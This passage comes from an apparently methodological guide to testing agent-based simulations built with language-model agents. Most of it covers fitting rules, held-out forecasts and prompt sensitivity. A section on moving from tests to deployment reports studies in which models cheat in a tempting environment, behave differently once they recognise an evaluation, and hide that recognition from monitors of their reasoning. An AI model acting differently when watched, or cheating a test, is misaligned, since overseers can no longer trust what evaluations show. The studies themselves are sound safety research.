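$$P(s_i=+1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-h_i}},\qquad h_i=u\,F_i+v\,H_i+g_i$$

where $F_i$ is the sum of the opinions of its friendly neighbors and $H_i$ is the same sum for the unfriendly ones. The fit determines the weights $u$ and $v$ and the agent's own leaning $g_i$, which depends on its persona and the question.

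El and colleagues measured the rule's accuracy, giving equal weight to agents that changed their opinion and agents that kept it, and equal weight to the two opinions. On this measure, always repeating an agent's last opinion scores 50% in one-step prediction. The fitted rule scored 75% to 86% for the four main language models on questions not used to fit it. In free-running simulations of the same groups, it scored 61% to 77%.

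The lead over simpler rules also sometimes disappeared in free-running simulations. For Llama-3.1-8B's answers to math problems on new random networks, the rule scored 76.4% in one-step prediction, compared with 64.5% for a rule that used only the group's average opinion. In free-running simulations, the two rules scored 60.8% and 60.5%.

The fit generalized to other kinds of network, although its free-running accuracy there ranged from 60% to 89%. In a test with 64 agents, half run by GPT-5.6-sol and half by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, its accuracy was about 80% in one-step prediction and just under 70% in free-running simulation. Friendly neighbors had a much stronger effect than unfriendly ones in all the main models, which helps explain why the groups tended toward agreement.

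The rule needs separate weights for friendly and unfriendly neighbors. When El and colleagues assumed that unfriendly neighbors push an agent away as strongly as friendly neighbors pull it closer, one-step accuracy fell to around 50% for some models. The rule still leaves out the content of the messages, so a strong argument and a weak one have the same effect.

### Better one-step predictions, worse group forecasts

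Itkin used El and colleagues' public data to test whether inputs that improve one-step prediction also improve forecasts for the group. Removing runs with inconsistent records left 9,455 group histories. He fitted surrogates with different inputs and compared them in 16 settings, which combined four language models, two types of question, and two tests. One test used new questions, and the other used new questions on new networks.

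Adding the neighbors' opinions to the group average lowered the one-step log loss in all 16 settings, and in 14 of them the 95% interval excluded zero. The error in the group's average opinion also fell in 14 settings, but the interval excluded zero in only six of them.

Opinions in this measure range from −1 to 1. On new questions, the neighbors' opinions reduced the group error by an average of 0.03 (interval 0.019 to 0.047). On new networks, the average reduction was 0.024 (interval −0.006 to 0.056). When Itkin gave all the surrogates information about personas and questions, the reduction on new networks rose to 0.031 and its interval no longer included zero. The neighbors' opinions probably help forecast the group, but much less reliably than they help predict the next step.

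Llama's answers to political statements on new networks show how far the two measures can diverge.

| Information used by the surrogate | One-step log loss | Group error |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own opinions and the round number | 0.224 | 0.171 |
| The same, plus the group's average opinion | 0.183 | 0.421 |
| The same, plus the neighbors' opinions | 0.145 | 0.531 |

Each addition improved the one-step predictions and made the group forecast worse. Itkin picked this case after seeing the results because the reversal was so clear, and it rests on only six statements. It still illustrates the risk of choosing a surrogate by log loss alone, which here would have meant picking one with three times the group error of the simplest.

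Two other inputs had a similar, milder effect. Adding opinions from earlier rounds improved one-step prediction in 15 of the 16 settings but did not clearly change the group forecasts. Replacing the sums of neighbors' opinions with averages, which removes the effect of how many neighbors an agent has, improved one-step prediction in 13 settings but raised the group error on new networks by 0.025. That fits Baumann and Starnini's finding that the number of contacts matters, although the networks and tasks were different.

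Using earlier opinions as inputs can cause problems when the training runs are short. Some of Itkin's later surrogates learned from runs of only three rounds, with each agent's first opinion and its opinion two rounds earlier as inputs. When there was no round that far back, the program used the first opinion instead. The two inputs were therefore always identical in the training data, and the fit could not separate their effects. They can differ in longer simulations, so two surrogates with the same training score can make different forecasts.

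### A simple model wins on new statements

For the final experiment, Itkin fixed the plan in advance and used 24 new statements. Itkin ran groups of 16 and 64 agents for six rounds with each of two models, a Gemma and a Qwen. The surrogates predicted rounds 4 to 6, using either the initial opinions alone or the first three rounds as well.

None of the planned comparisons of predictions from the initial opinions gave a clear result, not even the one between the network surrogate and a much simpler surrogate.

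The simple surrogate uses only two probabilities, the probability that an agent who agrees with the statement will still agree in the next round and the probability that an agent who disagrees will switch to agreeing. It does not use the network or other agents' opinions. For the forecasts made after three rounds, Itkin estimated both probabilities from those rounds.

For Qwen, this two-state model clearly outperformed a network surrogate whose overall leaning had been adjusted to the same three rounds. Its mean squared error was 0.0135, compared with 0.144. It also did better on a second score, which compares whole distributions of forecasts. For Gemma, neither surrogate had a robust advantage.

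The comparison doesn't show that networks are irrelevant, because the network surrogate kept most of its parameters from older questions, while the two-state model was fitted entirely to the group it had to predict. The two-state model also can't forecast the effect of removing some links or adding agents, because it includes neither links nor agents. But it is a good model to try first for a modeler who only wants to know how a running group will continue.

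### The inputs each forecast needed

These studies left out different information, and the resulting errors differed too.

| Study | Inputs needed | What happened without them |
|---|---|---|
| De Marzo and colleagues | Average opinion and group size | A curve from a small group predicts quick agreement in groups that are too large for it |
| Baumann and Starnini | The post, the number of contacts and the number who have shared | Cascades start too easily or fail to start |
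| Flint and colleagues | The agent's last five meetings | The predicted chance of each word winning is often far off |
| El and colleagues | Separate sums for friendly and unfriendly neighbors | One-step accuracy falls to about 50% for some models |
| Itkin | Neighbors' opinions for one-step prediction; no input helped every group forecast | One-step log loss rises in all 16 settings |

An agent without memory can respond only to its prompt, so the modeler can look there for inputs missing from the simulation. The modeler can change one item in the prompt at a time, such as the number of contacts, and check whether the agent's answers change. Any item that changes the answers belongs in the simulation, even if the theory behind the simulation doesn't include it.

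Measuring every combination soon becomes impossible. Baumann and Starnini needed about two million queries per post for two numbers. In the lake, five fishers who each request between 0 and 100 tons can produce more than ten billion combinations of requests in a month. The simulated fisher therefore needs a formula, such as a utility function with a choice rule, to predict choices in situations that nobody has measured. With a formula, the agreement that Baumann and Starnini could expect from their table is no longer guaranteed, and only a test on recorded groups can show how well the formula predicts those choices.

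### When identical groups end differently

Even a perfect simulation can't always predict what one particular group will do. El and colleagues ran each group four times with the same personas, network and question, and the repeated runs often ended differently. They therefore also compared how often each outcome occurred in the simulated and real groups, such as a group keeping its first majority or switching to the other side. The simulated frequencies differed from the real ones by an average of about 3 percentage points for math problems and 5 for political statements. The simulated agents changed their minds back and forth too often, but these errors largely canceled out at the group level.

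In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured how much identical groups can diverge. They asked agents from 13 language models to recommend songs from a list of 48. In some groups, each agent saw how many recommendations every song had already received. For each model, eight groups of 720 agents saw the counts with the songs in random order, and eight more saw the most popular songs first.

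When agents couldn't see the counts, large groups gave each song almost the same share of recommendations every time, but when they could, different songs became hits in different groups. In all 13 models, if the list put popular songs first, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its popularity among agents who saw no counts did. A simulation with perfect one-step predictions could still not predict in advance which song would win.

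Large populations became more predictable in the naming game, but size alone doesn't remove the effect of luck. A likely reason for the difference is that agents in the naming game remember only their last five meetings, whereas an early recommendation stays in the count permanently. A lake has some of this persistence because its stock carries over from month to month.

The modeler should therefore record several groups from the same starting point and compare the range of their outcomes with the simulation's. If 70% of real groups collapse under some condition, the best forecast for a single group is "collapse", which is right 70% of the time. Two real groups chosen at random end the same way only 58% of the time. El and colleagues use the rate at which repeated runs agree as a ceiling, so their ceiling can understate how well a simulation could do. A modeler can't expect more from a simulation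 that predicts a 70% collapse rate and a spread of collapse times similar to that of the real groups, even though it will be wrong about many individual lakes.

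## Finding out why a prediction failed

In Bhandary and colleagues' biosphere game, agents can attack one another and all draw on a shared stock. The hard-coded agents that best matched GPT-5 mini reproduced its totals but not its responses to changed prompts. The researchers chose these agents after seeing the language-model runs, so even the agreement on totals was not a held-out test.

Ten parameters controlled the hard-coded agents, and all twenty agents in a run shared the same values. Seven parameters set what an agent builds. The other three set how rich a target it prefers, how much of its force it will risk, and how often it goes through with an attack.

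The rules missed large changes. When agents could not declare their next attack in advance, 40% of runs ended in extinction and 65% of agents survived. With declarations, 7% of runs ended in extinction, but only 35% of agents survived. The hard-coded agents have no input for a neighbor's declaration, so no choice of the ten numbers could make them respond to one. A modeler could pick different numbers for each prompt, but only after seeing the prompt's effect.

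### Different rules, same totals

In the biosphere game, a larger stock at the end of a run could mean that the agents held back or that fewer of them were left to use it. The final stock in any one condition fits both explanations. Adding declarations raised the remaining stock and reduced the number of survivors, which fits the second explanation. But when agents could also see a record of their neighbors' honesty, the remaining stock rose from 40% to 54% of its initial level and survival rose from 26% to 32%, so a lack of survivors can hardly explain that increase in stock.

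For a starker example, suppose one kind of fisher in the lake always takes 10 tons a month and another always takes a tenth of the stock. If the lake starts full and the remaining fish double each month, both kinds take 10 tons each month, so no amount of data from that lake can distinguish them. If the remaining fish increase by only half each month, five fishers of the first kind empty the lake in month 3, but it lasts until month 11 with five of the second kind.

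Ecologists face the same problem with small mammals, whose numbers often rise and fall in cycles. *Post-Hoc Pattern-Oriented Testing and Tuning of an Existing Large Model* points out that researchers usually cannot identify the cause from the cycles alone. They learn more from how the cycles change with weather, latitude or type of predator.

More detailed data do not always solve the problem. In a bounded confidence model, agents listen only to opinions close to their own. *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model* (2025) describes difficulties in estimating a single parameter of such a model even when researchers can observe everything else about every agent. *Alleviating Non-identifiability* (2024) gives an example from simulated financial markets, where two parameter settings can represent different trading behavior but fit a flash crash equally well. Running a what-if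 test with every setting that fits about equally well, and reporting the range of answers, is safer than using one setting picked at random.

A model that predicts levels well can still get the changes between conditions wrong. In *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators*, Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023) built fast surrogates for a simulated epidemic. They trained some only on ordinary runs and others on a mixture that included lockdowns. For the most accurate type of surrogate, training only on ordinary runs gave 30% less error than training on the mixture when tested on new ordinary runs, but about 5.5 times as much error on a test set that included lockdowns. In one example, the surrogate trained only on ordinary runs predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections.

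A model with the wrong mechanism can still be useful. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, borrow the example of multiplying with two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, which gives good answers although most people don't multiply that way. Zhao and colleagues accept that a purely predictive model may be enough where someone can check its predictions against real outcomes. But for a new intervention, the modeler needs some reason to think the mechanism is right.

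### Symptoms and checks

When a held-out prediction fails, the modeler can go through the possible causes in the order below. The first checks are for chance, a changed language model and an unlucky wording, because each of these can produce any of the symptoms further down.

| Possible cause | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Too few repetitions | The prediction lies within the spread of repeated real runs | Record more groups |
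| Changed model version | The language model no longer behaves as it did in the calibration runs | Rerun some calibration scenarios with the old prompt and settings |
| Sensitivity to wording | Paraphrased prompts give results as far apart as the prediction and the real runs | Run several paraphrases |
| Communication the rules cannot express | Predictions hold for silent groups but not for groups that talk | Turn messages off, then replace them with a short summary |
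| Missing inputs | Errors depend on something in the prompt that the rule leaves out | Change only that item |
| Wrong beliefs about others | Predictions fail when the partners change | Tell the agents what the others will do |
| Wrong decision errors | The average choice is right but the spread is wrong, or predictions get worse with more rounds left | Repeat one state many times, in early and final rounds |
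| Wrong preferences | Choices differ from predictions in a consistent direction, even in a final round with a known partner | Change one payoff in the final round |

It is easy to underestimate how often a correct forecast will appear to fail by chance. Suppose the simulation correctly gives a 60% probability of collapse, and the modeler records ten real groups. Three or fewer will collapse about 5.5% of the time. In a study with twelve such conditions, the chance of at least one apparent failure of this size is 49%, even though every forecast is right.

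*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same model. Any difference between them is noise, so it shows how large a difference to expect when nothing has changed. Kaplan tested two small open models and used an AI judge to score their answers. Most of the noise came from the models themselves, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

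### Has the language model changed?

A prediction can fail because the provider changed the model but kept its name. Kaplan describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same model name. They found that the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. A modeler who had calibrated a simulation on the first version and tested it on the second could have wrongly blamed the simulation's rules for an error caused by the provider's update.

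To check for this, the modeler can rerun some of the original calibration scenarios and compare the new choices with the old ones. If the two sets differ more than two samples from the same version usually do, the language model or its settings have changed. The modeler should compare each kind of behavior separately, because a total can hide a change. In a preliminary run, Kaplan measured seven dimensions of behavior in models fine-tuned to drift. Two of the dimensions shifted clearly, but the overall score did not.

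A change can also stay hidden until someone alters a setting. Kaplan fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason before answering, on medical advice, varying the share that was harmful. With reasoning on, even a version trained on three-quarters harmful advice behaved like one trained only on correct advice, but behavior got steadily worse as the harmful share rose when reasoning was off. The rerun should therefore cover every reasoning setting the simulation is meant to represent.

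### Is it the wording?

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024) compared language-model agents with a standard model of changing opinions. In each step, one prompt turned an agent's numerical opinion into text, another updated the text after the agent read its neighbors' posts, and a third turned the result back into a number. The third prompt originally checked whether the opinion's sign was 1 and used −1 otherwise. A reworded version asked whether the sign was 1 or −1. With 20 fully connected Llama 2 agents, the rewording raised the share of opinions with the wrong sign from 11.8% to 44.0%. In a sparser network, the share rose only from 15.5% to 18.4%, so the effect of the rewording depended on the setting.

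When Ju and colleagues removed line breaks and apostrophes from all the prompts, the average error of Llama 3 agents fell from 2.1 to 1.2 on a scale from −5 to 5. These models are old, and newer ones may be less sensitive to such changes, but Pechon-Elkins and Chun's bluffing game shows that the way a prompt describes the rules can still matter a great deal.

The rewording changed only the prompt used to measure the agents' opinions, not the one used to update them. A prediction can therefore fail because of the measurement rather than the agents. Before changing a simulated fisher's preferences, the modeler should read a sample of replies and check that the program recorded the catches the language model chose.

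Kaplan asks most questions in six different ways and treats each set of six as a single observation. A modeler could do the same with the lake's rules. If six paraphrases give collapse rates from 30% to 70%, the failure of a 60% forecast on one of them is weak evidence about the decision rule. The modeler should then either make the claim about one exact prompt or predict the average over many prompts.

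### Messages, inputs and beliefs

If the agents can talk, the quickest check is to run the same groups in silence. If the simulation predicts silent groups well but not talking ones, it is missing something in the messages. The modeler can then replace the conversation with a short summary, such as "the group agreed on 10 tons each". If the summary has the same effect as the full conversation, the simulation's rule needs only the agreed number as an extra input.

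Such inputs can be simple. In a fishing game with the same 100-ton stock, *Social Priors* (2026) counts a broken promise when an agent's next request exceeds the last amount it committed to or the limit the group agreed on. Bhandary and colleagues similarly compare each declared attack with what the agent did next. Agents made many false declarations even without permission to lie, so a rule that treats every declaration as true would often be wrong. Permission to lie mainly increased how often agents announced one target and attacked another, from 17% to 34% of declarations. A modeler could add these frequencies to the hard-coded agents, but would have to measure them for each prompt.

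Missing inputs can matter just as much when agents do not talk to each other. Bhandary and colleagues added a line to the prompt stating how much of the biosphere was left. When the initial stock was large, the share left at the end fell from 73% to 57%, probably because the agents could see that they had plenty. When it was small, attacks fell from 284 to 223. The researchers ran only five groups per condition, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. The hard-coded agents' rules do not depend on the total stock, so they would predict no change.

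Wrong beliefs are harder to spot because they can look like preferences. If a fisher expects the other four to take 24 tons each from a full lake, it expects the lake to collapse whatever it does, so even a patient fisher gains nothing by holding back. A modeler who assumes the fisher expects the others to take 10 tons each will conclude from its large catch that it is impatient. Abels and colleagues avoided this problem by disclosing the partner's rule.

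The modeler can test for wrong beliefs by scripting the other four fishers and telling the language-model agent what they will catch. If the agent's catch then drops to 10 tons, impatience was the wrong explanation. The modeler can also ask the agent to forecast the others' catches and feed the answers into the simulated fisher's rule. The question is best asked in a copy of the conversation, because it could change how the agent plays. *Social Priors* reports that descriptions of AI users shape how much language models trust and cooperate, so even a line about who the other fishers are could change the forecasts.

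The modeler should attribute the failure to the preferences or the decision errors only after these checks. In a final round with a known partner, neither planning nor wrong expectations can explain a bad prediction. The modeler can then refit the parameters for either preferences or decision errors while holding the other set fixed, much as Abels and colleagues did in their restricted versions of the PBM, and see which change improves the predictions.

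### Replacing one agent at a time

Some faults appear only when agents interact. To find them, the modeler can start with five language-model agents in a silent lake and replace one with the calibrated, hard-coded fisher, then two, and so on up to five, leaving the prompts of the remaining agents unchanged. The table shows three invented patterns in which 20% of real groups and 60% of simulated groups collapse.

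| Collapse rate with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 hard-coded fishers | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| 20, 28, 36, 44, 52, 60% | Each simulated fisher is a little too greedy |
| 20, 55, 57, 58, 59, 60% | The language-model agents react strongly to the replacement |
| 20, 20, 21, 23, 30, 60% | The rule fails mainly when hard-coded fishers face one another |

In the second pattern, the replacement may have broken a convention. If the other four have settled on exactly 10 tons each, a fisher that takes 12 could set off a race to catch more, even though its own error is small. In the third pattern, the language-model agents may have been catching less to make up for a greedy neighbor, or the rule may be wrong at low stock levels that groups with language-model agents rarely reach. The remaining language-model agents' catches should show which of these two explanations is right, because they would be lower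 than usual only under the first.

Collapse rates alone are a poor way to measure the effect of replacing one agent, because the modeler would need about 440 groups per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 28%. Comparing individual catches takes fewer groups. The modeler can compare the hard-coded fisher's catches with those of the agent it replaced, and the other four agents' catches with their catches before the replacement. If the agents have different personas, the modeler should replace each one in turn. If the results change only when the third agent is replaced, that agent's parameters are probably wrong.

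The reverse experiment puts a single language-model agent among four hard-coded fishers. A twelve-month run then needs only 12 replies from the language model, compared with 60 for a full group. This experiment shows how the language model acts in situations that the simulation creates but that may be missing from the calibration data.

Individual choices also matter because a mixed group can produce the right total even when its members' choices are wrong. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared people's cooperation with that of language-model groups, some of which included random agents. The language models could reproduce the collective pattern without fully reproducing how individual people behaved. That comparison was with human behavior, but errors can cancel out in the same way when hard-coded fishers replace language-model agents.

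### Refitting and new test data

Once the modeler has found the fault, it makes sense to correct the rule and refit it to both the failed test runs and the original calibration data. The new version will probably predict better, but the modeler should still report that the original forecast failed. The old test runs cannot show whether the repair worked, because the modeler used them to choose it.

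Suppose a modeler tries ten worthless repairs. By chance, each appears to change the forecast's accuracy, and these apparent changes have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the changes are independent, the best of the ten repairs will appear to improve accuracy by about 4.6 points on average. Its expected improvement on new test data is zero.

Kaplan dealt with this problem by writing new questions. The preliminary run had shown the clearest shifts in self-interest and acceptance of human oversight. Kaplan chose those two dimensions for the main study but replaced all their questions, and reported results for them only from the new ones. The equivalent for the lake plan is to draw 60 new lakes and run each in all three conditions, which takes 180 more runs.

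The same applies after fixing a programming error. A wrong regrowth rate in the code needs correcting, but people search harder for errors after a disappointing result than after a good one. The modeler should rescore the old test to show what the correction changed, then confirm the result on new lakes.

Refitting can also help explain a failed prediction. If the discount factor has to be 0.95 to match fast regrowth and 0.80 to match slow regrowth, it probably isn't measuring a fixed degree of patience. The fishers may misunderstand regrowth, or expect the others to panic when fish are scarce. Keeping a separate discount factor for each condition would improve the fit, but the modeler would have no way to choose the right value for a third regrowth rate.

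### From the test environment to deployment

A simulation can pass every test in the lake and still be wrong about deployed agents. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar production situations, where agents on long tasks came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six had lower success rates in the evaluations, so some looked considerably less safe in tests than they were in use. The gap was largest for the models that most often voiced wrong ideas about what the evaluation was testing.

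In a follow-up experiment, telling the agents that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. But telling them the correct objective and telling them an incorrect one moved their success rates substantially in opposite directions. This suggests that an agent's guess about what a test measures can matter more than whether it recognizes that it is being tested.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes a small experiment in an environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding one sentence that called the environment part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and the comparison covers one environment. The result doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added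 sentence also hints at the objective by saying that the benchmark measures behavior.

Searching agents' reasoning for mentions of a test is not a reliable way to check whether they recognized it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite tests of two older models by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet the rate of unprompted mentions of being evaluated fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. Donnelly and colleagues then trained a model to mark its answer with a symbol when it recognized a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. None of the methods they tried for reading the model's internal activity reliably predicted the symbol.

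To correct for a model's recognition of tests, a modeler needs to know how much that recognition changes its behavior and in which direction. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's reviewers used internal readings to judge that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated its situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of either the size or the direction of the change.

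A held-out test in the lake cannot detect this problem because the calibration and test runs share the same artificial environment. If GPT-4o recognizes the lake as a test of cooperation and fishes with restraint, it will probably do so in both sets of runs. The simulation will then predict that restraint accurately, even if the same model would use up a shared computing budget in real use.

The modeler can look for such an effect by adding a different sentence to each version of the prompt, telling the agents that the lake is a test, that it tests whether they preserve a shared resource, or that it tests how much each of them can earn. If the catches change by more than the claim's tolerance, the fitted parameters depend on what the agents think the test is for. The modeler could also present the same payoffs as a realistic job, such as dividing up a computing budget.

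The most direct evidence comes from comparable decisions in deployment. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) ranks differences in behavior first among its types of evidence for test recognition, partly because outsiders can check them without a developer's internal data. For the lake, this would mean finding records of deployed agents that share a limited resource, freezing the simulation's predictions, and scoring them on those records. Such records will rarely match the lake's rules exactly, so a bad score could come from the different rules as well as from agents behaving differently in tests.

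## Using language models in place of hard-coded agents

If a hard-coded fisher keeps failing its tests, a modeler could replace its formula with a language model that decides the size of every catch. The simulation then becomes a generative agent-based model, like GovSim. The modeler no longer has to choose a utility function or fit parameters, and the agents can talk to each other. Whether the simulation still needs validating depends on whom the agents represent.

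### One turn in Concordia

*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) introduced Concordia, an early library for building such models. Its structure comes from tabletop role-playing games, in which players describe what they want to do and a Game Master decides what happens. In Concordia, a language model writes both parts. The memory system is based on the one in a simulated town that Park and colleagues built earlier that year.

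For Ana, one of five fishers, a month on the lake would go like this:

1. Ana receives an observation, such as "60 tons of fish are left, and Ben caught 14 tons last month". The program adds it to her long-term memory, a growing list of sentences.
2. The list soon becomes too long for a prompt, so several components condense it. One might keep a summary of who Ana is, another her current plan, and a third what she has just seen. Each component searches the memory for relevant entries and has the language model update a short text.
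3. The program joins these texts into a prompt and adds a question about what Ana will do next.
4. The language model answers in plain English, for example that Ana takes 12 tons and asks the others to take no more.
5. The Game Master compares this attempt with the grounded variables, which are quantities that the program tracks exactly, such as the stock. It writes a statement of what happened, updates the variables, and sends each fisher a description of whatever that fisher could observe.

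The component texts, the action and the event statement are all random draws from the language model:

$$z^i_{t+1}\sim p\big(\cdot\mid f^i(z_t,m_t)\big),\qquad a_t\sim p\big(\cdot\mid f^a(z_t)\big),\qquad e_t\sim p\big(\cdot\mid f^e(z^{\text{GM}}_t),a_t\big)$$

Here $p$ is the language model's distribution over texts, $m_t$ is Ana's memory, $z^i_t$ is the text of component $i$, and $z_t$ is the set of all her component texts. The functions $f$ arrange these texts into prompts. $a_t$ is her action, $e_t$ is the event statement, and $z^{\text{GM}}_t$ holds the Game Master's component texts.

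A hard-coded agent has a utility function and a choice rule in place of $p$. Vezhnevets and colleagues emphasize that nothing in a Concordia agent represents a utility function. The prompts instead follow a theory of James March and Johan Olsen, in which people ask themselves what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. An agent will pursue a goal if its prompt describes one, but the language model only continues a text. The modeler therefore doesn't have to specify payoffs, which helps when nobody knows how individual actions combine to produce them.

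This design needs many calls to the language model. If each of five fishers has three components, a month takes 15 component updates, five actions, five event statements and five observations. A twelve-month run then takes 360 calls, compared with 60 if each fisher simply names a catch. The 360 calls don't include updates to the Game Master's own components.

A language model acting as Game Master can also get the rules wrong, such as by letting Ana catch fish that no longer exist. Concordia allows ordinary code inside its components, so the modeler can compute the fish stock exactly and use the language model only to interpret free text. A held-out test of hard-coded agents needs this arrangement because otherwise a Game Master error could cause a prediction to fail.

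### A model of people or a sample of the target

If the simulated lake represents a fishing village, more runs only give a more precise estimate of what the language model does, which may still differ from what villagers do. But if the simulation represents five GPT-4o agents sharing a resource, running GPT-4o samples the behavior under study, much as a survey samples voters. More runs reduce the chance error, and the decision rule can't be wrong because GPT-4o makes the decisions. The lake is still a model of whatever resource the agents will share in deployment.

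Such a sample covers only one combination of model, prompt and scaffold (the software that gives a language model its memory, tools and turns). Even a small change to the prompt creates a new combination, in which the model can behave very differently. In SILICA, the benchmark from Bin Tareaf's study of twelve small open-weight models, asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step before answering lowered its cooperation rate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by 99 percentage points. Listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's rate by 58 points.

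Researchers can't sample future models, and extrapolating from current ones is risky. In SILICA's public goods game, final contributions fell with model size in the Qwen3 family, from 100% at 4 billion parameters to 0% at 32 billion. In the older Qwen2.5 family, they rose from 48% at 7 billion to 79% at 14 billion. Behavior also varied between releases, with Qwen1.5-7B cooperating in 7% of prisoner's dilemma rounds and Qwen2.5-7B in all of them. Larger models might follow more regular trends, but SILICA has no data on them.

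A modeler could prompt a current language model to act like a more capable successor. The current model would then be simulating a different system, and modelers couldn't validate its behavior against the successor's until the successor appears.

Hard-coded agents are more useful here because the modeler can vary their parameters beyond the values fitted to current systems. In the energy study, maximizers with a discount factor of 0.90 drained a scarce reserve, while those with 0.95 did not. This gives a conditional forecast that scarce reserves are at risk if future agents behave like maximizers with a discount factor of 0.90 or less. When a new model comes out, the modeler can use a small set of its recorded choices to check whether it falls in that range. The forecast applies only if the formula fits the new model's choices.

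### The record with people as the target

Vezhnevets and colleagues rank the kinds of evidence a modeler can offer for a generative simulation of people. The highest-ranked kind is new data that could not have influenced the model's parameters or design. Consistency with earlier theory ranks much lower.

By early 2025, few studies had the top kind of evidence. In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) examined 35 simulations of human social behavior with interacting language-model agents. Subjective checks were the main method in 22 of the studies and the only method in 15. As a main method, 14 studies compared their results with well-known social patterns, 12 asked researchers, crowd-workers or other language models to judge the results, and 12 used data from people. Some studies had more than one main method.

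Each of the subjective methods has a weakness. A language model that judges another model's output may share that model's faults. A simulation may reproduce a well-known social pattern because the language model was trained on the studies that first reported it.

Comparisons with human data can also test the wrong thing. Larooij and Törnberg give the example of simulated social media, which researchers build to study the effects of feed algorithms but often validate by comparing the style of simulated and real posts. Comparing how often users share the posts they see would be more relevant. In a preprint of the review, they add that most of the studies relied on a single run, and that none did the sensitivity analysis needed to identify which settings mattered.

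One person classified all the studies, so a few might belong in other categories. About half of the 35 studies included some objective comparison with outside evidence, whereas older agent-based models often had only informal arguments for their plausibility. The review therefore doesn't imply that hard-coded models of people have a better record.

SILICA systematically compared language models with people, using 9,115 runs across five kinds of experiment. The models' first contributions to a public good were often close to people's, but their later ones were not. The differences were larger when Bin Tareaf let players pay to punish one another. This option raises contributions in human groups, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models with enough data, by as much as 53% of the amount each player could contribute.

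Simple hard-coded rules sometimes matched human behavior better than language models did. People cooperate in about 20% to 50% of rounds in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and none of the twelve language models fell in that range. A Roth–Erev learner, which repeats actions more often the higher their past payoffs, cooperated in 42% of rounds. In the public goods game, the same learner barely lowered its contributions, while a rule of matching others' cooperation reproduced the human decline. Neither rule matched human behavior in every game, but both are easy to include as baselines in any study that uses language models to represent people.

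The most encouraging result comes from *General Social Agents*, which fitted prompts to human data and then tested them in other games. It started with a game in which two players each request 11 to 20 shekels and receive that amount. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20. Without special instructions, GPT-4o requested 19 in 87% of plays, while the students in the original experiment mostly requested 17 or 18.

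The researchers wrote ten prompts based on level-k theory. One, for example, told the model to vary between one, two and three steps of reasoning. They then searched for the mixture of prompts that best matched 108 students' choices. Nearly half the weight went to the prompt with one to three steps, and a third went to one with zero to five. The mixture reduced the divergence between the model's choices and the students' from 2.7 to 0.3. In two variants of the game that were not used for fitting, the divergence fell from 0.93 to 0.15 and from 0.95 to 0.28.

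For comparison, the researchers also fitted a mixture of ten prompts that each told the agent to pick one fixed number. It matched the original data perfectly but predicted both variants worse than GPT-4o without instructions. A mixture of historical figures put 89% of its weight on Julius Caesar and fitted even the original data badly.

The next tests of the level-k prompts used games that nobody had played before. In four new games with 955 participants, the prompts reduced error by at least 53% compared with uninstructed GPT-4o. The largest test used a random sample of 1,500 games, with about three people playing each. The table shows how many times more probability, on average, the fitted agents assigned to people's actual choices than each alternative did.

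| Alternative | Advantage of the fitted agents |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without instructions | 1.54 |
| Cognitive-hierarchy model | 1.48 |
| Game-theoretic equilibrium | 1.38 |
| Uniform guessing | 1.22 |

The fitted agents beat uniform guessing (last row) by less than they beat the other three alternatives, so all three must have predicted worse than uniform guessing. The cognitive-hierarchy model gave people's choices about 18% less probability than uniform guessing did. Its parameter value came from earlier studies, and refitting it might have helped. The test is therefore good evidence that fitted prompts can transfer to new games, but weaker evidence that language models predict people better than a well-fitted formula.

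Each person in this test made a single choice, so the test covers only how people begin, which is also where SILICA's language models did best.

### When measuring once is cheaper

Larooij and Törnberg estimate the cost of a modest generative simulation in which 100 agents each make ten calls per step for 100 steps. At 100 input tokens and 100 output tokens per call, a run takes 100,000 calls and 20 million tokens, which cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025. But a 100-token prompt is very short. With 2,000 tokens of rules and memory in each prompt, the cost rises to $24 per run, or $24,000 for a thousand runs.

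In the lake plan for a held-out test, the frozen forecast uses 180,000 simulated runs, which a computer can finish quickly with hard-coded fishers. The same number of runs with language-model agents would need 10.8 million replies, while the whole plan uses at most 18,600 replies.

But the plan's 180 main test runs already give the collapse rate in each of its three conditions. If the modeler cares only about those conditions, the simulation saves nothing. It becomes useful for further questions, such as how the collapse rate varies over 20 regrowth rates and ten lake sizes. Running each combination 100 times with language-model agents would take 1.2 million replies.

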